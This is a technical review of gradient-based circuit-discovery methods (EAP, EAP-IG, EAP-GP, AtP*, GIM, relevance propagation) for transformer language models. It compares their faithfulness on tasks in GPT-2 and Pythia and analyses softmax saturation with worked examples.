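Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG with five steps, and activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For all three methods, they used the same greedy search to build circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit was faithful. Activation patching shows how well the procedure works when the edge scores have no approximation error.

| Task | Example prompt and answer | Metric on clean / corrupted prompts | EAP-IG compared with EAP |
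|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "…John gave a drink to" → Mary | 3.80 / 0.03 (logits) | About equal |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → she | 0.88 / −3.22 (logits) | About equal |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" → 42 or higher | 0.81 / −0.46 (probabilities) | About 0.1 higher in small circuits |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" → Albania | 6.12 / −6.72 (logits) | At least 0.2 higher at every size |
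| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → are | 0.16 / −0.16 (probabilities) | Far higher below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other" → gems | 0.21 / −0.07 (probabilities) | Much higher, and the gap grows with size |

EAP failed most severely on subject-verb agreement, where its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. After Hanna and colleagues pruned the components without incoming edges, EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits were empty. Its 1,000-edge circuit kept 807 edges, compared with 916 for EAP-IG. The other methods avoided this failure by giving a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP seems to have missed.

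Marks and colleagues found a similar error on the same kind of task in Pythia-70M. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated those in the first MLP and the early residual stream, and integrated gradients improved these estimates considerably. They patched the first MLP's *output*, so the flat region must come later in the model. They scored by the difference in log probabilities, which equals the logit difference, so a flat metric can't explain their result either. If GPT-2 small behaves the same way, the gradient vanishes somewhere between the first MLP and the logits.

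The metric may contribute to some of EAP's failures. EAP-IG did better than EAP on all three tasks whose metric uses probabilities, but on only one of the three whose metric uses logits. The improvement on that one task, naming the country of a capital, shows that a flat metric isn't the only cause.

Integrated gradients didn't help on indirect object identification. Both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while activation patching quickly passed 0.8. All three methods used the same search, so the shortfall must come from the gradient scores. Activation patching had this advantage only when it used the logit difference as its metric, not KL divergence. On gender bias, both gradient methods passed 0.8 but trailed activation patching in circuits of up to 500 edges.

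On hypernymy, EAP-IG even outperformed activation patching. With KL divergence, it found a fully faithful circuit at 2,000 edges, while EAP's circuit reached about half that faithfulness and activation patching never found a fully faithful one. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit might do so well because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Redundancy is another possible explanation, because integrated gradients gives some credit to components that have backups, and those scores may predict faithfulness better than single-patch effects do.

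Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Miller and colleagues tested the manually identified indirect object circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the logit difference, and got scores below 0% and above 100% when they changed which activations they replaced and what they replaced them with. Hanna and colleagues tested every method in the same way, so their comparison is fair, but a gap of 0.1 between methods might not persist under another test.

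They repeated the comparison in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. EAP-IG was again better where the methods differed visibly. Hypernymy was again the hardest task. The collapse on subject-verb agreement didn't recur, although they didn't test very small circuits. They used only 100 examples per task and left out activation patching to save compute. Measuring faithfulness took longer than scoring the edges.

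### Three steps are nearly enough

Hanna and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 1 to 50 on three of the tasks. Two steps produced unfaithful circuits on the greater-than task. Faithfulness was about equally high with three or more steps, and they chose five to leave a margin.

They suggest that so few steps suffice because the path between matched prompts is short and a circuit may not require an accurate integral. But the three tasks were indirect object identification, gender bias and greater-than, where EAP-IG improves little or not at all on EAP. If one gradient does almost as well as five on these tasks, it's unsurprising that three do too. Subject-verb agreement, hypernymy and the capitals task would be a better test because the extra gradients make the most difference there.

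With two steps, adding the gradient at the midpoint made the greater-than circuits worse, since EAP's circuits were only about 0.1 less faithful than EAP-IG's. We would expect this if the gradient for some edges peaks sharply near the middle of the path. Two steps can double the score of such an edge, so it would outrank edges that matter more. The midpoint is also an unnatural blend of two year tokens, which could produce a misleading gradient.

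### Better circuits without better estimates

The obvious explanation for EAP-IG's success is that it predicts the effects of activation patching more accurately. Hanna and colleagues tested this and found only partial support:

- The scores of EAP-IG had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the activation patching scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower.
- The estimation error of EAP-IG was not consistently lower, and the difference between the two methods was tiny compared with the errors themselves.
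- Across all edges, EAP's ranking agreed *better* with that of activation patching, as measured by Kendall's rank correlation.
- Among the top-ranked edges, EAP-IG generally agreed better with activation patching only up to about the first 50.

These results are compatible because the measures emphasize different edges. A few edges with large effects dominate the Pearson correlation. Kendall's correlation counts all pairs of edges equally, and in GPT-2 small 94% of the pairs contain no edge from the top 1,000. Kendall's correlation therefore mostly measures the order of edges that won't be in the circuit.

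A single attention head can also show why the total error barely falls. Suppose the corrupted prompt changes both where the head attends and what it copies. The gap between its two scores goes from −8 to +8 along the path, and the value at the first position goes from 0 to 1, while the other value stays at 0. We then patch either the query or the value into the clean run:

| Patched input | True drop | EAP | EAP-IG, exact integral |
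|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

EAP estimates the value edge's effect exactly but misses the query edge. EAP-IG finds both edges but estimates each effect at half its true size, because it also averages over blends in which the other input is partly corrupted. The absolute errors add up to about 1 for either method, but a circuit needs both edges, and only EAP-IG would rank both highly. Hanna and colleagues didn't check whether queries and values behave this way in GPT-2 small. If queries and values do, that would explain how EAP-IG finds edges that EAP misses without reducing the average error.

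Dhamdhere and colleagues had seen a similar split in an image classifier, where the measure that better predicted the effects of individual filters was worse at choosing a useful set of them. Activation times gradient correlated better than conductance with the effects of ablating single filters (0.92 against 0.79). They note that single ablations favour the gradient, since removing one filter is much like taking a discrete gradient. But when they trained new classifiers on the five highest-ranked filters, accuracy was 69% with conductance and 57% with activation times gradient.

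One missing edge can affect a circuit's faithfulness more than hundreds of correct ones. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits with about 250 edges or more overlapped more with the activation patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but were far less faithful. Hanna and colleagues found that overlap also doesn't reliably indicate how faithful one task's circuit will be on another task. The circuits for hypernymy and for naming countries had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the countries task, but the countries circuit reached only 0.20 on hypernymy.

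### Are important edges often flat at both ends?

Most of the important edges that EAP misses seem to be saturated only on the clean prompt, with a usable gradient on the corrupted prompt. For a head that is saturated on both prompts, the clean-corrupted average is no better than EAP, while five steps of EAP-IG come close to the true effect. If many important edges were like this, the clean-corrupted average should find much worse circuits than EAP-IG. It did worse only on subject-verb agreement, where Hanna and colleagues describe EAP-IG's advantage as slight.

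This makes sense on the indirect object task because nothing in the corrupted prompt favours Mary over John. A head that chooses between the two names should therefore divide its attention about evenly, which is where the softmax is steepest. In three other tasks, however, the corrupted prompt produces the opposite answer, such as "key" instead of "keys" or one capital instead of another, so a head that chooses between the answers could be saturated on both prompts. Yet the clean-corrupted average did about as well as EAP-IG on the gender bias and capitals tasks.

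This evidence has several limitations. Averaging over prompts can hide saturation. If a head has a gap of ±8 on 90% of the prompts and ±2 on the rest, its clean-corrupted score is 0.047, about nine times the score for ±8 alone. This score is only 5% of the true effect, but it may be enough to put the edge in the top 1,000 of 32,491. EAP-IG with five steps can also miss a narrow peak, so it is an imperfect standard. On the indirect object task, the two methods tie but both fall well short of activation patching, so they may be missing the same edges.

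Zhang and colleagues measured one edge from that task whose gradient was near zero at both ends of the path. This is compatible with the tie in whole-circuit faithfulness if such edges are rare or other edges can replace them. One could compare every edge's clean-corrupted score with its activation patching effect to see how many edges have a large effect but a score near zero.

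## Replacing the straight path with an adaptive one

EAP-IG takes its gradients at evenly spaced points on a straight line, so it wastes some of its few samples on edges that are flat at both ends. Zhang and colleagues designed EAP-GP to avoid this by using the model's gradients to choose the points. In most of their tests, it found more faithful circuits than EAP-IG but took nearly five times as long. The reasoning behind the method is weaker than its results, because its path isn't guaranteed to reach the corrupted input and can move mostly in directions that were never flat.

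### How EAP-GP builds its path

EAP-GP starts at the clean input and looks for nearby points $\gamma$ where the model's output $G(\gamma)$ is closer to its output on the corrupted input.

1. Start at the clean input, $\gamma_0 = x$.
2. Compute the squared distance $\|G(\gamma_j) - G(x')\|^2$ between the current output and the corrupted output, and take its gradient $g_j$ with respect to $\gamma_j$.
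3. Move one unit of length against this gradient: $\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - g_j / \|g_j\|$.
4. Repeat until the path has $k$ steps. Zhang and colleagues use five.
5. Average the gradients of the loss over the $k$ points visited, and score each edge as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_v L(\gamma_j).$$

The last step applies EAP-IG's formula to different points. The gradients in step 2 determine where the path goes, and those in step 5 are used to score the edges.

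Zhang and colleagues define the path on the activation of an edge's source. Taken literally, this would need a separate path for each of the 157 sources in GPT-2 small. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe the toolkit CircuitKIT in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. CircuitKIT instead starts the path at the clean prompt's embeddings, so all edges can share one path.

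### Adaptive paths in image attribution

The idea of fitting the path to the model comes from work on image classifiers. To reduce noise, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) defined *adaptive path methods* in *Guided Integrated Gradients*. In these methods, the path depends on the model as well as on the two inputs. In one example, the output barely changed over the last 70% of the straight path from a black image to a photograph, but the pixel gradients stayed large.

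Of the pixels that haven't yet reached their final value, their method, Guided IG, moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients at each step. The path ends when every pixel matches the photograph, so completeness holds. On ImageNet photographs, agreement with human markings of the object rose from 0.655 to 0.712 for an Inception model. On retina scans, it fell from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised it to 0.863, but EAP-GP has no such constraint.

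Guided IG tries to avoid large gradients, whereas EAP-GP looks for them. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also avoid steep regions by looking for the path along which the output changes least in total. Crossing a flat region adds nothing to this total. On such a path, all attributions have the same sign, so none cancel. This would suit circuits badly, since heads that work against the correct answer should get the opposite sign from heads that support it.

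The method most similar to EAP-GP is *IG2*, by Zhuo and Ge (2024). Its path has the same name, GradPath, and nearly the same step rule, although the EAP-GP preprint doesn't cite it. IG2's path starts at the image being explained and follows the gradient that brings the model's internal representation closer to that of a reference image from another class. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), an earlier method, Adversarial Gradient Integration, also follows gradients and stops at an image that the model misclassifies.

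Zhuo and Ge use the point where their path stops as the baseline, rather than assuming that the path reaches the reference image. They multiply the gradient at each point on the path by the step taken there, so the attributions add up to the difference in output between the input image and the stopping point. All the path methods that Sarpong and Commey compare have this property, called completeness. EAP-GP keeps the path from *IG2* but drops both the baseline and the multiplication by the path's own steps.

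The new baseline may have been more useful than the new path. On images of defects in silicon wafers, Zhuo and Ge first kept the straight path and replaced the black baseline with GradPath's stopping point. Agreement with expert markings rose from 0.732 to 0.845. Using GradPath as well raised agreement only to 0.849, though adding it helped more on their other measures.

### More steps make a longer path

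The step rule doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted activation, although Zhang and colleagues write that it ends there. With $k$ steps of length 1, the path can't get further than $k$ from where it started. Many inputs also give similar outputs, so the path may match the corrupted output at a quite different point. A path through the embeddings can also change words that both prompts share, which a straight path never does.

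Suppose the gap between the head's two attention scores is +8 on the clean input and −8 on the corrupted one, and one step changes the gap by 1. The true drop in the head's output between the two inputs is 0.999.

| Steps | Gap where EAP-GP stops | EAP-GP estimate | EAP-IG estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 3 | +5 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 5 | +3 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 10 | −2 | 1.48 | 0.999 |
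| 16 | −8 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Unlike in EAP-IG, where more steps sample the same path more finely, adding steps to EAP-GP makes the path longer, so its estimate can go from far too low to far too high. With ten steps, the path covers ten sixteenths of the distance, including the steep part, but the formula multiplies the average gradient by the whole distance. This gives the covered part a weight of 1.6 and the rest a weight of zero. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives the general rule that, on the straight path, unequal weights break completeness unless the output changes only where the weight is 1.

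Multiplying each gradient by the path's own step, as Zhuo and Ge do, would give 0.93 with ten steps, close to the actual change in output of 0.88 up to the point where the path stops. EAP-GP uses the straight-line difference instead, so it loses completeness even for edges that leave the embeddings, where EAP-IG keeps it.

The result also depends on the scale of the activations. If one step changed the gap by 3.2 instead of 1, five steps would reach −8 and give 0.95, the same as EAP-IG. In GPT-2 this scale is nearly arbitrary. If we doubled everything written to the residual stream, layer normalisation would keep the outputs the same. But each EAP-GP step would cover half the fraction of the distance between the prompts, so the scores could change. EAP-IG's scores wouldn't change, because the activation differences would double and the gradients would halve.

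### A flat start gives a poor direction

Dividing the gradient by its length gets the path out of a flat region, since even a tiny gradient then produces a full step. But this doesn't change the gradient's direction, which saturation also affects. If one head is saturated and another isn't, nearly all of the gradient comes from the unsaturated head.

We can add a second head to the example, with a gap of +1 on the clean input and −1 on the corrupted one. The model's output consists of the two heads' outputs, and the metric is their sum. At the clean input, the gradient of the squared distance is 271 times as large for the second head as for the first, which is saturated. The first step therefore moves the second head's gap by almost 1 and the first head's by 0.004.

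| Head | True drop | EAP | EAP-IG, 5 steps | EAP-GP, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap +8 to −8 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Gap +1 to −1 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

EAP-GP ranks the two heads in the wrong order, as plain EAP does, even though it was designed to recover components like the saturated head. Larger steps would help, and the problem may well be less severe in GPT-2 than in this example. Still, there is no reason in the step rule to expect the path to leave the flat regions that matter.

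### Why the ranking could still improve

Only the ranking of edges by score matters for choosing a circuit. If EAP-GP overestimated every important edge by the same proportion, it would choose the same circuit as a method with exact scores. The factor $z'_u - z_u$ still gives a score of zero to edges whose source activation is the same in both prompts.

The new points could improve the order. Once the path has found a steep region, its samples come from places where the output is changing, so the edges that carry the change stand out. The path may also expose backups. Zhuo and Ge illustrate this with the function $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$, explained at (3, 3) with a reference of (0, 0). On the straight path, $x_1$ is always the larger term, so $x_2$ gets no credit. GradPath lowers $x_1$ first, until $x_2 - 1$ is the larger term and $x_2$ gets a gradient. Backup heads in a transformer could gain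 credit in the same way.

The third explanation is the path's length rather than its direction. EAP-IG averages over prompts that are partly corrupted everywhere, which can halve the scores of a query and a value that are both needed. A short path stays near the clean prompt, so the rest of the model stays closer to the state in which activation patching tests each edge. Comparing EAP-GP with a straight or random path of the same length could separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues compared EAP-GP only with EAP and EAP-IG.

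### Results in three sizes of GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues used the six tasks from the original EAP-IG experiments. Their best-known result is for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small at 97.5% sparsity, which leaves about 812 of the 32,491 edges:

| Method | Faithfulness | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s |

This is a substantial gain, to about the level that activation patching reached in Hanna and colleagues' experiments. The improvements of "up to 17.7%" that Zhang and colleagues report in the conference version's abstract seem to refer to this difference, which is in percentage points.

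The gain depends heavily on the size of the circuit, though. At 99.0%, 98.7% and 98.1% sparsity, EAP-GP and EAP-IG are within 1.5 points of each other on this task. EAP-IG's score falls by almost four points when the circuit grows from 97.8% to 97.5% sparsity, which explains part of the gap at 97.5%. The preprint gives no error ranges, and changes like this suggest differences of a point or two mean little.

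The results on subject-verb agreement are stronger evidence. EAP-GP beat EAP-IG at all seven circuit sizes, by nearly 23 points at both 99.0% and 98.7% sparsity. It also beat EAP-IG at every size on hypernymy, and in 34 of 42 comparisons across all six tasks in GPT-2 small.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL. This table gives the faithfulness of EAP-IG and then EAP-GP at 97.5 to 97.6% sparsity:

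| Task | Small | Medium | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 62.5 → 80.1 | 69.5 → 72.9 | 81.3 → 83.0 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 84.6 → 96.1 | 98.8 → 98.4 | 99.0 → 98.6 |
| Gender bias | 91.0 → 91.1 | 91.4 → 92.9 | 100 → 100 |
| Capital and country | 91.6 → 93.7 | 84.2 → 87.4 | 89.3 → 92.4 |
| Hypernymy | 55.6 → 67.2 | 69.9 → 79.6 | 88.7 → 93.6 |
| Greater-than | 99.5 → 99.0 | 94.0 → 97.9 | 98.6 → 99.1 |

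The large gain on indirect objects shrinks to 3.4 points in GPT-2 Medium and 1.6 in XL. Hypernymy keeps more of its gain, with a 14-point lead in XL at 99.2% sparsity. At equal sparsity, larger models have larger circuits. A circuit with 2.4% of the edges has about 800 in GPT-2 small but more than 50,000 in XL. The scores near 100% suggest that a better ranking has less room to help in larger circuits.

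The greater-than results are inconsistent within the preprint. The running-time table gives 97.6% for EAP-IG and 99.8% for EAP-GP, while the six-task table gives 99.45% and 98.98% at the same sparsity. The two methods are so close on this task that either could be ahead. On gender bias, the text reports a lead of about two points, but the six-task table shows a lead of only 0.1 points at 97.5% sparsity.

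They also compared the circuits with ones researchers had found by hand. On the greater-than task, EAP-GP recovered nodes and edges with higher precision and recall than the other two methods. On the indirect-object task, the three methods performed similarly, though EAP-GP started out slightly worse.

### Steps and running time

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of steps from 3 to 20 on the indirect object and gender bias tasks. Four or five steps were enough to find faithful circuits, and using more than five sometimes gave worse results. They suggest that ranking edges by absolute score may add edges that hurt performance. They also write that $1/W$, where $W$ is the length of the gradient, grows near the corrupted input and amplifies oscillations there.

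That second explanation needs a correction, because dividing by $W$ keeps every step at length 1. Since the steps can't shrink, a path close to its target will overshoot and then move back and forth around it, producing samples that add little information. In the single-head example, if a path reached −8 after 16 steps and stayed nearby, its estimate would fall from 0.999 to 0.80 by step 20. The number of steps therefore needs tuning for each model, whereas in EAP-IG more steps give a better approximation of the same integral.

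The extra time comes partly from building the path, which needs its own forward and backward passes. Each point also depends on the previous one, so the points for one prompt can't run in parallel. Kapishnikov and colleagues note the same limit for Guided IG. Extra passes at each step would roughly double EAP-IG's running time, but Zhang and colleagues measured a factor of 4.7. EAP-IG could take about 23 steps in that time. The additional steps probably wouldn't close the gap on indirect objects, where Hanna and colleagues saw little benefit from more steps, but on subject-verb agreement and hypernymy they would make the comparison fairer than giving both methods five steps.

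### A test in another toolkit

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists EAP-GP next to EAP-IG as an improvement on EAP. Seth and colleagues provide a separate test. They ran all three methods in CircuitKIT on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, but scored whole heads and MLPs instead of edges:

| Method | Faithfulness, rest corrupted | Faithfulness, rest set to zero | Hand-found heads recovered | Time, including evaluation |
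|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 of 15 | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 of 15 | 87 s |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 of 15 | 140 s |

The first column is closest to the faithfulness test used for EAP-GP, and all three methods reach the maximum there, so it can't be used to rank them. EAP-GP recovers one more of the known heads. But when Seth and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to zero, EAP-GP does far worse than the others, and plain EAP does best.

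Setting components to zero also removes what the two prompts have in common, such as their grammar, which these methods aren't designed to find, so a circuit can do badly on that test and still explain the difference between the prompts. The experiment neither confirms nor refutes the 17.7-point gain, which was for much sparser circuits made of edges. It used one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues say they didn't intend it as a general ranking. They estimate that EAP-GP needs about twice as much compute as EAP-IG, and recommend EAP-IG as the default.

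## Correcting the softmax gradient directly

EAP-IG and EAP-GP take gradients at more points without changing the backward pass. Other methods work at the clean input and change how they propagate effects through the model. AtP* replaces the softmax gradient with the exact change in the attention weights, which removes the error that saturation causes in a single head. GIM flattens the softmax in the backward pass so that redundant attention scores also receive some attribution. Relevance propagation replaces gradients with rules for distributing the output, but the rules in use either keep the ordinary softmax gradient or ignore the attention scores.

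### Recomputing the attention weights

AtP* (Kramár et al.) recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and uses a linear approximation only for the effect of those weights on the metric.

As before, $A_k$ is the clean attention weight on position $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. To patch a query, we combine the corrupted query with all the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives new weights $A_k^{\text{patch}}$. The estimated drop in the metric is

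$$\sum_k \big(A_k - A_k^{\text{patch}}\big)\, g_k .$$

A key at position $t$ affects every query that can attend to $t$, so its formula has a second sum. If $A_{ik}^{(t)}$ are the weights at query position $i$ after we patch only that key, the estimated drop is

$$\sum_{i \ge t}\, \sum_k \big(A_{ik} - A_{ik}^{(t)}\big)\, g_{ik} .$$

In the head with two positions and values 1 and 0, patching the query moves the gap between the scores from +8 to −8, and the first weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003. The gradient is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so the estimated drop is 0.999. This is exactly the true drop, whereas attribution patching estimated 0.005.

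The estimate is exact only because this metric is linear in the attention weights. Suppose instead that the head's output $h$ sets the gap of a second head to $-8 + 16h$, and the metric is the second head's output. Patching the first head's query still lowers the metric by 0.999. Attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.00003, because the gradient passes through two saturated softmaxes. The correction removes the error at the first head but not at the second, so it predicts a drop of 0.005, about 1/185 of the true effect. AtP* would therefore help most with queries and keys that have few saturated heads downstream.

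Kramár and colleagues suggest the same kind of correction for MLP neurons when scoring edges. They estimate the change in the neuron's input linearly and then apply the activation function exactly. A GELU neuron whose input goes from −3 to +3 would then get its full output change of 3 instead of nearly nothing.

### From cubic to quadratic cost

The query correction takes about as much computation as the attention step of an ordinary forward pass. The key correction takes more, because with $T$ tokens each head has $T$ keys to patch, and each patch changes up to $T$ weights at each of up to $T$ query positions. Recomputing all these weights takes on the order of $T^3$ operations, or a billion per head for 1,000 tokens.

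But patching one key changes only one score for each query, so the softmax reduces to a sigmoid and we don't need to recompute the other weights individually. The new weight on position $t$ is

$$A_t^{\text{patch}} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{A_t}{1-A_t} + \Delta s_t\right),$$

where $\Delta s_t$ is the change in the score. The weight that position $t$ gains or loses comes from the other positions in proportion to what they already have. With $\bar g_{-t}$ again the weighted average of $g$ over those positions, the metric changes by

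$$\big(A_t^{\text{patch}} - A_t\big)\,\big(g_t - \bar g_{-t}\big).$$

We can compute all the averages $\bar g_{-t}$ for one query from a single sum, $\sum_k A_k g_k$. Each query-key pair then needs only a fixed amount of work, so the total is on the order of $T^2$ operations, or a million for 1,000 tokens. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

In this form, the attribution patching estimate is $A_t(1-A_t)\,\Delta s_t\,(g_t - \bar g_{-t})$. The correction replaces $A_t(1-A_t)\,\Delta s_t$ with the actual change in $A_t$ and keeps $(g_t - \bar g_{-t})$. This corrects the estimate under saturation, where $A_t(1-A_t)$ vanishes, but a score whose position contributes the same as the others still gets zero.

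AtP* accounts for the normalisation in the softmax, although Edin and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that it does not. The shortcut derived in the AtP* appendix depends on the other attention weights adjusting so that the total stays at 1. AtP* does give redundant scores almost no credit, but this is correct because patching only one of them has almost no effect.

This becomes a problem for EAP edges into keys, which can lower several redundant scores at once. In the example with scores of 8, 8 and 0, lowering both high scores to −8 has a true effect of 0.999, but adding the estimates for the two keys gives only 0.0003. To get the right answer, we would have to put all the changed keys into the softmax together, as the query formula already does with its scores.

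Edges also take more computation to correct, because each upstream component moves the query or key by a different amount, so each edge needs its own recomputed softmax. Scoring the edges into the queries and keys of GPT-2 small takes about ten times as many multiplications as in EAP for a 20-token prompt, according to Kramár and colleagues' formula. The correction needs no extra passes for each edge, so it would still take far less computation than activation patching. Kramár and colleagues ran their experiments on nodes, so we don't know how much the correction would improve a circuit made of edges.

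### Finding the important parts of Pythia models

The correction recovered many of the queries and keys that attribution patching had missed in Pythia-12B. To measure how many forward passes this saves, Kramár and colleagues ranked the nodes by each method, checked them in that order with activation patching, and counted the passes until they had found the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects. A perfect ranking needs $K$ passes, but if one of those nodes is ranked 10,000th, finding it takes 10,000 checks.

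The test used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching already needed less compute than the alternatives that use no gradients, such as patching random subsets of nodes and working out which ones mattered. AtP*, which combines the query and key correction with a second change called GradDrop, needed even less. The few important nodes that AtP* still missed greatly increased the compute needed to find all of them, and finding only 90% of the important nodes took much less.

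Both methods did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text, so they don't seem to need a carefully matched corruption. But both did notably worse on the indirect object task when Kramár and colleagues patched clean activations into the corrupted run, and the researchers have no satisfactory explanation for this. They recommend the query and key correction for attention nodes, but plain attribution patching for MLP neurons, whose outputs don't feed straight into a softmax.

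GradDrop deals with cancellation, not saturation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer. Its true effect is 0.1, but if the gradient estimate of the second effect is −1.0, the total estimate is zero. GradDrop runs the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the second effect, the estimate is 1.0. In a 36-layer model, the average would be about 0.03, which is still too low but no longer zero.

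In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three badly missed neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect if most of the direct effect cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Averaging over many prompt pairs makes GradDrop less useful, because the same effects rarely cancel on every pair. It is also less useful for edges, since effects that cancel at a node can show up separately on the edges that leave it.

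### GIM flattens the softmax

Edin and colleagues designed GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) to estimate the joint effect of redundant scores instead. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and modifies the backward pass in three ways.

GIM's first modification is to the softmax gradient. In the backward pass, GIM recomputes the attention weights at a *temperature* of 2, dividing every score by 2 before applying the softmax. This lowers the large weights and raises the small ones, and GIM computes the gradient from these flatter weights. In the two-position head, this reduces the score gap used in the gradient from 8 to 4 and raises the estimated drop for the query from 0.005 to 0.28 (or to 0.14 if we also divide the gradient by the temperature, as the chain rule would). The estimate is still well below the true drop of 0.999.

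In the self-repair example, raising the temperature to 2 increases the third position's weight from 0.00017 to 0.009, so lowering either of the first two scores shifts more weight to it. The estimated effect of lowering either score from 8 to −8 rises from 0.0013 to 0.07. The two estimates add up to 0.14, compared with a joint effect of 0.999. The higher temperature therefore helps with both saturation and redundancy, but it doesn't compute either effect exactly.

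The effect of the flattening on the weights also depends on prompt length. Suppose one position has a score of 8 and 300 others have scores of 0. At the normal temperature, the first position has 91% of the weight. At a temperature of 2, it has only 15%, so the backward pass uses weights that fall mostly on other positions. Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of 2 based on results for Gemma-2 2B on two datasets and used it for all models.

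GIM's second modification holds the scaling factor in layer normalisation fixed, so that the gradient leaves out the self-repair that normalisation causes. Kramár and colleagues had analysed the same change as a way to estimate patching effects. For a toy model that only normalises its input, they found that fixing the scale helps when the clean and corrupted vectors have similar lengths but point more than 60 degrees apart. For small patches, it mostly makes the estimate worse. Patches to single edges are usually small, so the change makes more sense in GIM as a way to leave out self-repair than as a better approximation.

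The third modification corrects for double counting when two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied together. Let $Q = 4X$ and $K = 5X$, with $X = 3$. Their product is 180, and setting $X$ to zero removes all of it. But the gradient with respect to $X$ is 120, so multiplying it by the change of 3 gives 360, twice the actual effect. GIM halves the gradient at such products, which occur between queries and keys, between attention weights and values, and inside gated MLPs.

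Edin and colleagues call this an oversimplification, because one component's output may affect the query much more than the key. It also works poorly for a single edge into a value. Patching that edge doesn't change the attention weights, so nothing is double-counted, and the halving cuts a gradient that was already correct to half its size. Gradients to queries and keys are cut to a quarter, because they pass through two products and are halved at each.

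### Which parts of GIM help?

Evaluating whole circuits takes a lot of computation, so Edin and colleagues tested GIM by using it to find the input tokens behind a model's prediction. They compared it with other gradient methods on six datasets, including ones for yes-or-no questions, fact checking and sentiment. They measured how much the prediction weakened when they removed the highest-ranked tokens and when they kept only those tokens.

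GIM could be compared with AttnLRP, the strongest of the other methods, on five Llama and Qwen models. GIM scored better in 38 of 60 comparisons, AttnLRP scored better in 14, and they tied in 8. Half of GIM's 14 losses were on Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

They then removed GIM's modifications one at a time in five models. Counting the scores in their table gives the following results:

| Modification removed | Worse | Better | Same |
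|---|---|---|---|
| Halving at products | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed layer normalisation | 51 | 7 | 2 |
| Higher softmax temperature | 37 | 18 | 5 |

The higher temperature, designed for attention self-repair, helps least consistently of GIM's three modifications. Removing it worsened all 12 scores for Llama-3.2 1B but improved 10 of the 12 for Qwen-2.5 1.5B, though many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Most of GIM's advantage on input tokens seems to come from the other two modifications, which don't involve the softmax.

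More direct evidence that the temperature works as intended comes from the self-repair cases identified in Llama-3.2 1B, where the modified gradient matched the effect of ablating two scores together better than the ordinary gradient did. But the method was developed by trying different techniques and keeping those that best approximated joint ablation, so we would expect it to do well on this test.

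In a layer-by-layer comparison in the first version of the paper, GIM did best in the early layers, while integrated gradients was slightly ahead in the middle and late ones. Each modification may remove a little error, which would help more in early layers because gradients pass through more softmaxes and normalisation steps to reach them. Self-repair, or any other error that accumulates with depth, could produce the same pattern. Edin and colleagues motivate each modification separately, but say they still lack a deeper theoretical explanation of why it improves faithfulness.

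GIM needs only one backward pass, and applying it to circuits means putting its gradients into EAP's formula. Edin and colleagues expect its gains for tokens to extend to edges because the modifications are the same for both. But the ablation doesn't test this for each modification. A token can influence the output through values even if its influence on attention scores is badly estimated, while an edge into a query can influence the output only through attention scores.

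### Sharing out relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the components of the previous layer, then divides each component's share among its own inputs, and so on. These shares are called *relevance*. In a linear layer, an input $x_i$ that reaches output $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

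The shares add up to the incoming relevance, similar to the completeness property of integrated gradients, but computing them takes only one backward pass. Nonlinear steps need their own rules, and the result depends on which rules are used.

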